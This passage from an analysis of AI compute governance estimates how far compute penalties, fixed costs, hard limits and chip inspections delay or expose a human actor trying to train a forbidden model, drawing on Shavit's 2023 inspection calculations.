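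How much this helps an evader depends on how often it needs to use the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10,000 extra tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Doing this for a million questions takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a five-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. An evader with a few hard problems to solve could easily supply that much compute, whereas a company with a billion users would need many times more.

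Systems gains come from tools and software that organises a model's work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues point out that these systems often cost little compared with pretraining, and that others can freely copy the method once somebody publishes it.

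Asset gains come from things most developers don't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. At *g* = 3, that would be more than six years of progress. That result is for particular tasks, though, and Goemans and colleagues say that gains from restricted assets are very hard to estimate.

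A gain that everyone gets shortens the evader's wait for a fixed capability, just as a better training method would, but it doesn't change how many times more compute the evader needs than an open developer. A gain that only the evader has offsets the penalty. If a state's secret data cuts the compute needed for some military task by a factor of 3, it immediately cancels a penalty of 3 for that task, but it doesn't help the state's other models.

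The base model still matters. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a better base model can improve elaborate systems more than simple ones, so an evader with a weaker base model may also get less out of its tools.

### Hard limits and fixed costs

Some designs would make a forbidden run impossible instead of inefficient. If a chip stopped working unless its operator renewed a licence, and nobody could get around this, no amount of extra chip time would make up for a missing licence. *M* would then be infinite, and the formula would give no date. A limit on the size of runs blocks a capability only until algorithmic progress allows a run within the limit to reach it, whereas a penalty keeps the evader behind open developers even after that. The useful figure for a size limit is the largest run that remains possible.

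A fixed cost is the same for every run, so it adds proportionally less to a larger one. If preparation costs as much as 10²⁴ FLOP of computing, it doubles the cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but adds only 1% to a run of 10²⁶. A penalty measured on a small test run would greatly exaggerate the burden on a large run if it included this cost.

A fixed delay doesn't scale with *g* either. Adding three months of preparation to a penalty of 3 gives a total delay of 15 months at *g* = 3 and 8.7 months at *g* = 10. But an evader that can prepare while it waits for better methods loses only the longer of the two periods, so in both these cases the preparation adds nothing.

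### The chance of detection

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check to catch a forbidden training run. In the proposed system, chips save fingerprints of the model in their memory at random times. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for tampering and compare the fingerprints with the training runs the operator has declared.

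Shavit found that using fewer chips for longer raises an operator's chance of evasion by less than 5%, because inspectors get more opportunities to check each chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and inspectors check 25 of them a month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3,000 chips for about three months. Inspectors make 75 checks, each with a 3% chance of finding a chip from the run, so the probability that they miss all of them is 0.97⁷⁵, or about 10%. If 1,000 chips do the same work in nine months, inspectors make 225 checks with a 1% chance each, and the probability is 0.99²²⁵, also about 10%. This simplified calculation assumes that checking a chip from the run always exposes the run.

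The chance of escaping detection depends on total chip time, which a compute penalty increases. An evader who starts at once with a penalty of 3 needs 9,000 chips for three months, and the chance of escaping falls from 10% to about 0.1%. An evader who waits a year at *g* = 3 needs only 3,000 chips, which brings the chance back to 10%. After another year, 1,000 chips are enough and the chance is 47%. Shavit likewise notes that inspectors have to check more chips as algorithms improve. To keep the chance at 10%, they would have to check about three times as many chips each year as the year before.

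Shavit estimates that checking a world stock of ten million chips for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of detection, would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the limit, since a fingerprint taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation. It also depends on inspectors knowing about all the chips and catching the run within 30 days of its end, by which time the evader may already have copied the model.

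### A lower penalty with better protection

Two invented designs show why the ranking by *M* isn't enough. A strict network cap has a penalty of 10 but only a 10% chance of exposing a hidden run before it finishes. An inspection scheme has a penalty of 2 and a 90% chance. Suppose that governments stop any run they discover and that the evader tries only once. At *g* = 3, and counting from when an open run would have finished, the designs compare as follows:

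| | Network cap | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute penalty | 10 | 2 |
| Equivalent delay | 25 months | 7.6 months |
| Chance that the evader has the model after one year | 0% | 10% |
| Chance that the evader has the model after three years | 90% | 10% |

The cap is better for a government that needs two years to build a defence, while the inspections are better for one that wants to keep the model out of the evader's hands for longer, even though their penalty is a fifth of the cap's. The inspections may also discourage the evader from trying. But their advantage shrinks if a discovered evader can start again, because with three independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. The advantage disappears if governments can detect the run but can't stop it.

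A verifier should therefore report both the delay and the chance of detecting a run of a stated size before it finishes. It should also report the penalty with the stages it covers and their shares of compute, and give any hard limits or fixed costs in their own units. For the inspections in the table, it would report a penalty of 2 on the whole programme, a delay of 7.6 months at *g* = 3 or 3.6 months at *g* = 10, and a 90% chance of detecting the run before it finishes.
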